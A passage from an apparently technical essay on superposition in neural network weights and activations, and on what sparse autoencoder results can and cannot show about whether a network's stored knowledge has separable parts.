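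The two-item memory with eight weights has superposed storage without superposition of features. Each item's trace changes all eight weights, but the two keys are orthogonal directions in the four-dimensional sending layer, and the two values are orthogonal directions in the two-dimensional receiving layer.

It is tempting to object that this memory is just the lookup table seen from another angle. If we rotate the axes of the sending layer until the two keys lie along the first two units, the weights become

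$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with one column per item and two spare units. The objection is correct, and it brings out another difference between the claims. Whether two items share a weight depends on the choice of axes, but a rotation doesn't change the angle between two feature directions. The choice of axes matters more in a network that applies an activation function to each unit, because rotating the axes then changes what the network computes. And once there are more items than sending units, no rotation can give every key its own unit.

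The module that McClelland and Rumelhart trained on fifty dogs is a larger example of superposed storage. Whether its activations are also in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the 24 values in a pattern, each has its own unit and there is no activation superposition. If each dog is a feature, fifty features share 24 dimensions. McClelland and Rumelhart left this question open, since they allowed that even a simple property such as a colour might be a pattern over many units.

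The bottleneck in *Toy Models of Superposition* has activation superposition only. With three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, its weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As in the lookup table, each feature has its own input unit and so its own column, but here the three columns point in overlapping directions. When only the first feature is active, the network multiplies the other two columns by zero, so changing them would not affect the activations. For this reason, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) treats the columns as the model's true mechanisms, which its algorithm should recover.

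Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, read the same model in another way. They look at how strongly each input feature affects each output, which before the bias and ReLU is the dot product of two columns. For the three features above, the strengths are

$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's task is to copy each feature, so the off-diagonal entries should ideally be zero. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted nonzero entries interference weights. Every column of $W$ affects five of the nine connection strengths, so if the stored items are the connections rather than the columns, the toy model does share its weights. For this model the columns seem the better choice of stored item, because deleting a feature's column keeps the other features, while no change to a single column removes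 just one unwanted connection.

To get both kinds of superposition, the keys must overlap as well as the values. Call the three directions above $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and store the associations from $a_1$ to $a_2$, from $a_2$ to $a_3$ and from $a_3$ to $a_1$:

$$W = a_2a_1^T + a_3a_2^T + a_1a_3^T = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & -1.30 \\ 1.30 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $a_1$ produces $1.5a_2$, and the other two keys work equally well. Subtracting the first trace doesn't remove the first association, because the other two traces together still make $a_1$ produce $0.5a_2$. The three directions sum to zero, so the responses to $a_2$ and $a_3$ determine the response to $a_1$. Removing the first association therefore requires changing at least one of the others.

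*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses large memories of this kind, with random directions for both keys and values, and shows that training can easily produce them. With a simple loss that falls as the memory's output for each key points more towards the matching value, a single step of gradient descent gives exactly the sum of outer products.

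### Why overlap on both sides forces weights to be shared

Suppose that two layers of width $m$ each carry $d$ features, with $d$ greater than $m$. Let $a_i$ be the feature directions in the sending layer and $b_j$ those in the receiving layer. With a plain dot-product readout, feature $i$ affects feature $j$ with strength

$$b_j \cdot (Wa_i).$$

There are $d^2$ such strengths but only $m^2$ weights. Each strength is a weighted sum of the weights, so at most $m^2$ of the strengths can be chosen freely, and those determine the rest. With 100,000 features and a width of 1,000, a million weights determine ten billion strengths.

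For example, the three directions in a plane sum to zero, so their strengths into any one receiving feature must also sum to zero. If that feature should respond to $a_1$ with strength 1 and to the other two with strength 0, the closest available strengths are ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓.

The toy model has no shared weights only because each of its matrices has superposition on just one side. Every weight into or out of the bottleneck connects to a unit outside it that stands for one feature. When the layers on both sides of a matrix have more features than units, at least two features must use the same unit in each layer. A weight between two such units carries signals from several features to several features, so it can't be matched to a single feature by its source or its destination. Shared weights can also occur without activation superposition, as the two-item memory shows.

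Bushnaq and colleagues built such a case by inserting an identity matrix, which passes activations on unchanged, into the bottleneck of a toy model with five features in two dimensions. The matrix before it has a column for each feature, but the identity matrix has only two nonzero weights, and all five features pass through it. They therefore expected it to have two components, both needed on almost every input. But if the five feature directions form a regular pentagon, adding five traces, each connecting a feature to itself, gives 2.5 times the identity matrix, so one can't tell from the weights alone whether they hold five items or two general-purpose parts.

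Chris Olah described this forced sharing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) under the name "weight superposition". He started from the connections that the features would ideally have and mapped each one into the smaller matrix as an outer product. If the ideal strength from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is $s_{ij}$, the weights are the sum of all the terms $s_{ij}\,b_ja_i^T$. This has the same form as a sum of memory traces, with one trace for each connection. The interference between the connection from $i$ to $j$ and the connection from $k$ to $l$ depends on

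$$(a_i \cdot a_k)(b_j \cdot b_l).$$

Two connections interfere with each other only if they overlap at both ends. The interference scales with the product of the two overlaps, so if both are 0.1, the product is only 0.01. However, there are far more pairs of connections than pairs of features.

Olah and colleagues later came to doubt that the weights are always a sum of separate traces, one for each item. Suppose two features share one dimension, along the directions $+1$ and $-1$, and the next layer should double both. A single weight of 2 does this. But the trace for doubling the first feature is 2, and so is the trace for the second, because the two minus signs cancel, so their sum is 4, twice the correct weight. Splitting the weight into 1 + 1 doesn't give each feature its own part either, since removing one half leaves neither feature doubled. In this example, the overlap in activations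 leaves the weight with no separate part for each item. Olah and colleagues add that with other arrangements of the features, the items share their weights only partly.

Sharing weights doesn't let a network compute more features than it has weights. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for several kinds of task, such as computing many logical ANDs, producing $n$ output features takes at least on the order of $n \log n$ parameters and $\sqrt{n \log n}$ neurons. Representing $n$ features without computing them can take as few as on the order of $\log n$ neurons. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, a million features can be represented with about 20 neurons, but computing them takes at least about 4,500. Shi and colleagues caution that the bound applies to a network design that must be able to handle every task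 in a large family, so one particular task may need less.

### Both kinds in a trained language model

Researchers usually assume that language models have both kinds of superposition, but they have to find the features before they can check for superposition in activations.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, avoided part of this difficulty by including features that are known in advance. Their transformer has one layer, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own direction, so there are sixteen times as many token directions as dimensions. The direct path from the current token to the prediction of the next one has 16.8 million token-to-token connection strengths, which depend on 2.1 million weights.

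Some of these connection strengths make no sense. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the network mostly outweigh it, but any effect it does have makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues conclude that it is an interference weight, since nothing in training would have made it large if each strength could be set separately.

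Turner and colleagues also used a transcoder, a form of sparse dictionary learning that replaces a feed-forward layer with a larger set of features. This expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The researchers could delete the least effective 70 percent of these connections with almost no loss in accuracy. In a random sample, however, nearly half of the connections improved the predictions on average, which suggests that the model has many more helpful connections than parameters. This is good evidence that the connections share weights, but the exact number means less because it depends on the chosen features. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer connections.

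Comparing networks may also reveal which weights are interference. Olah and colleagues twice trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each time from a different random start. The wanted weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

### Memories that last for one text

Some language models have a memory that is hard to classify as either weights or activations. In linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, the model computes a key and a value for each token it reads and adds their outer product to a matrix $C$. Later in the text, it multiplies $C$ by a query vector to retrieve the values whose keys are similar to the query. This is the outer-product memory again, and *SWGDN* (2026) notes that it has the same interference between overlapping keys. But the model builds $C$ from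 the text it is reading and starts a new matrix for each new text.

Such a matrix consists of "fast weights", an idea that *Higher-order Linear Attention* (2025) traces to a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut. *Proteus* (2026) describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 version, which uses two networks: the fast one reads the sequence, and the slow one sets the fast one's weights. The slow network's weights are trained in the ordinary way. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) treats "fast weights" and "hidden states" as two names for the same matrix.

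$C$ can reasonably be called either weights or activations, depending on what counts as one input. If each token is a separate input, $C$ outlasts the input and later signals pass through it, as they would through weights. If the whole text is one input, $C$ disappears with it, like any other activation. The same question applies to a lesser degree to the 1985 module, because most of each dog's trace faded before the next dog appeared.

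An item can be stored in $C$ without being represented in the layer's output at that moment. Suppose a story mentions early on that the narrator's sister is called Ann. The model might add an association between "sister" and "Ann" to $C$. A few pages later, when the current sentence is about the weather, the association is still stored, in the sense that the right query would retrieve "Ann". The layer's output represents "Ann" only when such a query is made.

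However, $C$ is also a list of numbers computed from the text, so it can be treated as an activation vector. The presence of a particular key-value pair is then a feature, and its direction is the outer product of the key and the value. Suppose $C$ has 64 rows and 64 columns, and a text could pair any of 100 keys with any of 100 values. That makes 10,000 possible features in 4,096 dimensions, with only a few present in any one text. If a decoder can tell which pairs are present, $C$ has superposed storage as a weight matrix applied to later tokens and activation superposition as a vector computed from the text. The interference is the same in both cases, because the dot product of two feature directions is the overlap of their keys times the overlap of their values.

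The key-value cache in ordinary attention can have activation superposition without superposed storage. It holds a key and a value for each earlier token. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (Anokhin, Yasafova et al., 2026) describes this cache, too, as a network of fast weights, with one hidden unit for each pair. The key supplies the unit's incoming weights and the value its outgoing weights. The cache is a lookup table, since one can delete a pair without changing the others, but the vectors in it may still carry overlapping features.

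Anokhin and colleagues changed this arrangement in a model whose cache has a fixed number of slots, where each new pair normally replaces the oldest one. Their version adds new material to the slots that match it best, so one slot can combine material from several tokens. With up to 128 slots, this predicted text better than replacing the oldest pair, but the advantage shrank as the cache grew. Combining items seems to help most when there are few slots for storing them separately.

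The dispute about whether knowledge in the weights has separate parts depends on which of these memories holds an item. Clearing the cache or the matrix $C$ would erase what the model had stored about Ann, but not the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a slow network generates new fast weights for every input, those fast weights can't retain that fact either, because they keep nothing from one input to the next. The fact must be stored in the slow weights, which are the weights that weight-level holism is about.

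## What sparse dictionary learning tests

Researchers don't know in advance which features a trained language model represents, so they estimate them from its activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

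### From activations to a dictionary

To fit a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose one place in the network, such as the output of its middle layer, and run a large amount of text through the network. At each token they record the activation vector $h$. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns this vector into a code:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

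$$\hat h = Dz + c.$$

Here $U$ and $D$ are the autoencoder's weights, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. The entries of the code are called latents, and there are usually many times more latents than entries in $h$. The columns of $D$, each of length 1, form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is $c$ plus a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by its latent. If the activations are a sum of feature directions, researchers hope that the columns of $D$ will match those directions and that the latents will match the features' values.

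Training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots)$$

over the recorded vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. It also makes the active latents too small. If a single latent is active and its correct value is 1, the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.9 for $\lambda = 0.2$. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each token, BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold below which it counts as zero.

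A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct feature values. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit and two features, the features cancel when both are active. An autoencoder with the directions $+1$ and $-1$ then rebuilds $h = 0$ exactly but gets both feature values wrong.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of the network being studied. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, avoided more powerful ways to find a sparse code, such as a step-by-step search for each input, because these might recover features that the network itself can't access.

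The autoencoder never receives the weights of the network being studied. It also normally gets no information about how later layers use the activations, so Bricken and colleagues could use a latent's effect on the output as a separate check. Shi and colleagues describe one exception, end-to-end training, which minimises the change in the network's output when reconstructions replace the activations. The later weights then influence which directions the autoencoder learns, but the method still doesn't divide those weights into parts.

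### Four claims about a dictionary

The hypothesis that a sparse autoencoder can test has two parts. On the kind of text used, the activations at the chosen place are close to sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and those directions mean something and affect the network's behaviour. It helps to divide this into four claims, which become roughly stronger down the list:

1. The activations are decodable: an encoder can turn each activation vector into a few latent values that are enough to rebuild it.
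2. The latents are interpretable: each is active on inputs that have something in common that a person can describe.
3. The network causally uses the latents: changing one changes the output in a way that fits its description.
4. The dictionary is unique: its directions are the network's own features, rather than one of many equally good ways to describe the activations.

Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels and warn that evidence for one level isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, editing a latent can change the output as expected even if the latent mixes two of the network's features.

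### Rebuilding the activations

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They recorded 8 billion activation vectors and fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions to them. To measure how much a dictionary captured, they replaced the activations with their reconstructions and compared the damage to the network's predictions with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Reconstructions from the dictionary they studied most, which had 4,096 directions, did 79 percent less damage than setting the activations to zero, and those from the largest dictionary did 94.5 percent less.

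It was unclear at the time whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

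Part of this success comes from having so many directions to choose from. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted dictionaries of 73,728 directions to Gemma-2-2B, an open model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. With about 160 latents active per token, an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85 percent of the variance. When they fixed the directions at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, it still explained 58 percent. Learning the directions helped, reducing the unexplained variance from 42 percent to 15, but a figure such as 65 percent means little without a random dictionary to compare it with.

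The variance along a direction also needn't match its importance to the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who divided a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The first part, a sum of a few directions that make particular words more likely in the output, held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent. A dictionary could therefore explain 90 percent of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the model's answer.

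Board games allow a stricter test because we know which properties the activations ought to contain. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) fitted sparse autoencoders to a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. They selected latents that were active almost only when the board had a particular property, such as a certain piece on a certain square, and used them to reconstruct the board in new games. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1. Autoencoders fitted to an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.01, so the latents contained information the model had learned. Linear readouts trained with the right answers scored 0.98, so the latents missed some of that information.

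### Describing the latents

One latent in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the model behaves like this. To see whether the typical latent was also interpretable, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

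The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are often more abstract, and many respond to the same thing in several languages. One latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text.

People can't rate millions of latents, so researchers usually leave the rating to a language model. The model describes a latent from examples of text on which it is active, and the latent is scored by how well the model can then predict from the description where else it will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, and fitted sparse autoencoders to the resulting activations.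 In the larger models, the latents scored about as well as those of the trained network. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred. The scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent input vectors than on trained weights.

Defenders of the method replied in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They argued that a random network still has latents that respond to one particular token, and that these are the easiest to describe and predict. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, and found many single-token latents along with others that they could not sensibly describe.

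Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. In trained models, the latents of later layers respond to a wider range of tokens than those of earlier layers, a difference that doesn't appear in random models. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the latents, because a dictionary can score high on average just by recording which word is present.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This dictionary scored 0.88 on the automated test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted one. A direction that meets this restriction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine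 of about 0.02. The restricted dictionary can therefore still learn a good deal, so its high score is weaker evidence against the unrestricted dictionary than a high score for entirely random directions would be.

### Changing the latents

Changing latents can affect the output in sensible ways, which would be surprising if latents only reflected patterns in the text. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent for Arabic script to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they fixed a latent at a high value, the network produced text that matched the latent's description. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports similar effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, including for latents related to deception and bias. It also says that researchers lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation.

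An effect on the output isn't enough to single out the learned directions, because later layers also respond to changes along many others. Korznikov and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which an edit must change one fact and leave related ones alone. For example, copying some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The unrestricted dictionary scored about 0.72, and the one held near its random start scored 0.73. Entirely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Trained and control dictionaries all scored around 0.5 at the other two places tested in the model, so the test couldn't distinguish them there.

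Another experiment shows a clearer advantage for learned directions. Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient in a sentence about two people. They tested whether changing a few latents could match the effect of swapping in activations from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse on this test than trained ones.

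Sparse autoencoders have done less well against simpler methods. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ways of detecting concepts and steering a model's output in a benchmark called AxBench, and the dictionary methods weren't competitive with prompting or fine-tuning. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply whose title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary logistic regression also detected concepts better than latents did, on average. These results matter for choosing a tool, but they are weak evidence about whether a dictionary has found the network's features, because a method that learns from labelled examples of one concept could do better even if the dictionary contained the right direction.

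Some of the tests are unreliable. SAEBench, a standard set of eight measures, includes two that remove a few latents and check whether this affects only the intended concept. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that nobody should use either to evaluate sparse autoencoders. On one of the two measures, in an artificial data set with 16,384 known features, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked above a dictionary with 4,096 of the correct directions and exactly the right values for them.

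### Many dictionaries for the same activations

The latents that researchers find depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 directions, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 directions, they found three. One responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 directions, they found many more. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network has a large set of fine-grained features, and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of them. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters less than it might seem.

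The loss can also cause splitting. Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to 1 when an object is red and the other when it is square. A dictionary made of the two axes gives a red square the code $(1, 1)$, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dictionary also contains the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, a single latent with value $\sqrt 2$ can represent the red square, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly, so training favours the one with a separate latent for red squares. In that dictionary, the "red" latent is inactive for red squares.

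Similarly, in the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which has its own latent. Setting the latent for "short" to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of that word. They call this absorption. Anyone using the first latent to find words beginning with S would miss "short", even though the words that activate the latent do begin with S.

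In an extreme example from Makelov and colleagues, the data form just two round clouds in 100 dimensions, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries improved both reconstruction and automated descriptions for every design, but absorption got worse in all but one. The exception, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations using only its own directions.

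Evidence on whether different training runs produce similar dictionaries is mixed. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer network from a different random start and matched each latent to its closest counterpart in that network. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Leask and colleagues (2025) fitted two dictionaries of 3,072 directions to the same network and found that 94 percent of the directions in one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in the other.

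Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents which reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents have weak individual effects, but together they tend to span the same subspace in each run, though their individual directions differ. Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that a dictionary contains the network's own features, because the same loss could favour the same latents in every run. For example, a latent for red squares could keep appearing even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

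Learned features can be compared directly with the true ones only in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, while three other autoencoder designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

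This demonstrates that a dictionary can reconstruct activations without finding the features behind them, but the failure rates may not carry over to language models. The artificial features are independent, which probably makes them easier to find than real ones. They are also very crowded. A decoder that searches for sparse values needs a width proportional to $k \log(d/k)$. That expression is about 101 here, and the actual width is 100. If Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features with 160 active at a time, the expression would be about 980, less than half the model's width. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than a rejection of the method.

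### What remains after reconstruction

Some of the unexplained variance should come from features that are too rare for a dictionary of a given size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. Larger dictionaries do reduce the residue, but perhaps not to zero. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which puts the unexplained fraction of the variance at

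$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

for $n$ latents. This gives about 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. The limit of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation, so a different method or a much larger dictionary might do better. But the residue isn't random, because larger dictionaries mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

The residue, the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, can also affect what the network does. Marks and colleagues (2025) used latents to explain how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, removing the residue severely disrupted the model, so the latents account for the behaviour only when the residue is left in place.

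Another difficulty is that some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transferring only the part of the activations in this plane from one input to another had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer. Such circles could still come from compressing several correlated features with one direction each, as Prieto and colleagues propose.

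If a circle is one feature, a sparse dictionary describes it awkwardly. With one latent active at a time and 12 directions evenly spaced around the circle, a point halfway between two directions is 15 degrees from each, so the reconstruction misses 6.7 percent of the point's squared length. With 24 directions, it misses 1.7 percent. Larger dictionaries will therefore keep dividing the circle into narrower pieces, each with a reasonable description, but none representing the whole circle.

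### More latents than dimensions without superposition

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so having more latents than the activations have dimensions doesn't establish activation superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

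In the example of red squares, the dictionary has three overlapping, interpretable directions in two dimensions, but the layer was built with one unit for each of two properties. Similarly, a dictionary can use 24 latents for a single circular feature in a plane. If "red square" also counts as a feature, the layer does represent more features than it has dimensions. But the autoencoder can't show whether later layers use "red square" as a separate feature or just read "red" and "square" from their own units, because it doesn't analyze those layers.

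Heap and colleagues suggest that the text, or its token vectors, may already be in superposition, and that a random network preserves this structure. Alternatively, the network itself may add superposition. In the first case, the activations could really carry more features than dimensions, but training would not have produced the superposition.

### The same activations from different weights

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't test for superposed storage. It compares dictionaries for one set of activation vectors, and networks that store their items differently can produce the same vectors. For example, of the small memories described earlier, the one with eight weights stores both items in every weight, while the lookup table gives each item its own column. Both memories store the values $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so recall produces only these two vectors in the receiving layer. If both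 networks recall the two items equally often, an autoencoder fitted to that layer gets the same data from each. It can find a direction for each value, reconstruct both perfectly and pass any test that relies on these activations, but the result will be the same whether or not the items share weights.

The two networks do differ in their sending layers. The memory with eight weights spreads each key over all four units, while the lookup table uses one unit for each key. A second autoencoder might find these keys, but to draw a conclusion about storage we would also need to work out how the weights connect each key to its value, which neither autoencoder does.

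## What separable activations imply about the weights

A defender of weight-level holism can accept that sparse dictionaries divide activations into meaningful parts, and argue that this is beside the point:

1. Researchers fit dictionaries to activations, not to weights.
2. Different weights can produce the same activations on the same data.
3. Holism is about what a network keeps from one input to the next, which is its weights.
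4. Success with dictionaries is therefore no evidence against holism.

The third premise is true by definition. The other two are true as well, but they support the conclusion less than they seem to.

### Different weights, same activations

The second premise follows from simple algebra. If $M$ is a matrix that turns every activation vector $x$ in the data into zero, then $(W + M)x = Wx$, and adding $M$ to the weights changes none of the recorded activations. The memory with eight weights receives only the keys $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, so one such change is

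$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix recalls $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ exactly as the old one did. The lookup table's activations differed from this memory's in the sending layer, but the new matrix's activations match in both layers. The two matrices give different outputs only for inputs that never occur, such as $(1,0,0,0)$, for which the old one gives $(1,0)$ and the new one gives $(2,0)$.

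In a large network there is less room for such changes. A nonzero $M$ exists only if the recorded vectors fail to span the space, and in this example they span two of its four dimensions. The billions of vectors that Bricken and colleagues recorded probably span all 512 dimensions of their layer. Even then, the weights aren't fully determined, because a dictionary fitted at one place in the network doesn't constrain how earlier layers produce the vectors. For instance, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change any later activations. Researchers who record a network's activations normally have its weights too, so they don't have to infer them, but they lack a way to divide the weights into parts.

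Activations can be used to tell something about separability even when they don't determine the weights. Subtracting ½ from each of the eight weights removed only the first item from the old matrix. It has the same effect on the new matrix and on any other matrix that recalls these two values from these keys. Whether a linear layer allows such a change depends on the relationships between its keys, which are activations.

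This is a weak kind of separability, though, because a similar subtraction would work on a matrix of random numbers. The subtraction only has to cancel whatever the matrix produces for one key. It shows that the item can be removed, but not that training gave the item its own part of the weights.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

The first premise is true of how researchers fit dictionaries. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list it among the method's limitations, noting that a dictionary divides up the activations around a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. They add that the latents depend on the data set used to fit them, although the network's weights are the same whatever text it processes.

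Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation seem likely to find "features of the activations", which help to explain the statistics of the vectors, rather than "features of the model", which its computations use. The latent for red squares is an example if later layers read only "red" and "square". In the discussion of the post, a commenter suggested that one could notice from the activations alone that a space splits into two independent factors. The reply was that this doesn't show whether the model uses the factors separately. The commenter also asked whether the post contained any knockdown argument, and was told that it did not, which was why the title said "may be".

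The objection applies to reconstruction scores and descriptions, but not to all the evidence for dictionaries. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent for Arabic script to zero, the change passed through the weights after that layer and affected the network's predictions. This kind of experiment tests whether the weights respond to the latent's direction in a way that fits its description, but not whether they do so through a part that serves no other feature.

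### Discrete causes on a particular occasion

The case against the holist starts from Ramsey and colleagues' claim that their networks lacked discrete, meaningful states that play a causal role on some occasions and not on others. A feature seems to be such a state if researchers can describe it and removing it changes the output as expected. It is active on some inputs and zero on the rest.

Suppose a network has one feature for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train, and either is enough to activate a third for "the butler is lying". If the third feature activates when the hotel feature is active and the train feature is zero, then the hotel feature led to the conclusion, which answers the question about Clouseau. This answer is the same however entangled the weights between the features are.

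But the answer covers only half of the common-sense view. In another of the 1990 examples, Alice can both send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant at her office. She wants to do both, but perhaps she goes only because she wants to see her assistant. Without that desire, her desire to send e-mail might have made her go. On the common-sense view, then, a belief or desire can be present without having any effect. A feature whose value is zero is absent rather than idle, so if the network still has the corresponding belief or desire, it has it in the weights.

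Latents also differ from beliefs in content. Most latents found in language models stand for things and topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic script, while a belief is that something is the case. An active latent for the bridge shows that the network is processing something related to it, but not which of the things it has learned about the bridge it is using. Features for whole propositions may exist, but a network could also store "the hotel is closed" as a connection from a feature for the hotel to a feature for being closed. Ramsey and colleagues allowed for this in networks where single units stand for features. They wrote that a strong positive connection between two such units might count as representing that if the first feature is present, so is the second.

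### The disposition to produce a feature

The 1990 objection that activation patterns don't last applies equally to features. The objection that a network has at most one pattern at a time is now weaker, because a single activation vector can be a sum of many features. Those features are far fewer than all of a person's beliefs, but perhaps no fewer than the beliefs a person is using at a given moment.

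Features also help answer the objection to treating beliefs as lasting dispositions, which was that nobody could say whether a particular disposition had played a part in the reaction to something else. The disposition to produce the hotel feature plays a part in the reaction to the butler's story if the story activates that feature and the reaction would have been different without it. So this part of the 1990 argument fails if language models have features of the right kind.

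It is a further question whether these dispositions are separable in the weights. Sometimes they provably are. Take the directions $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and recall that the readout $(1, -0.75)$ gives the value of the first feature without interference. To remove that feature from an activation vector $h$, one subtracts the readout times $a$, which is the same as multiplying $h$ by

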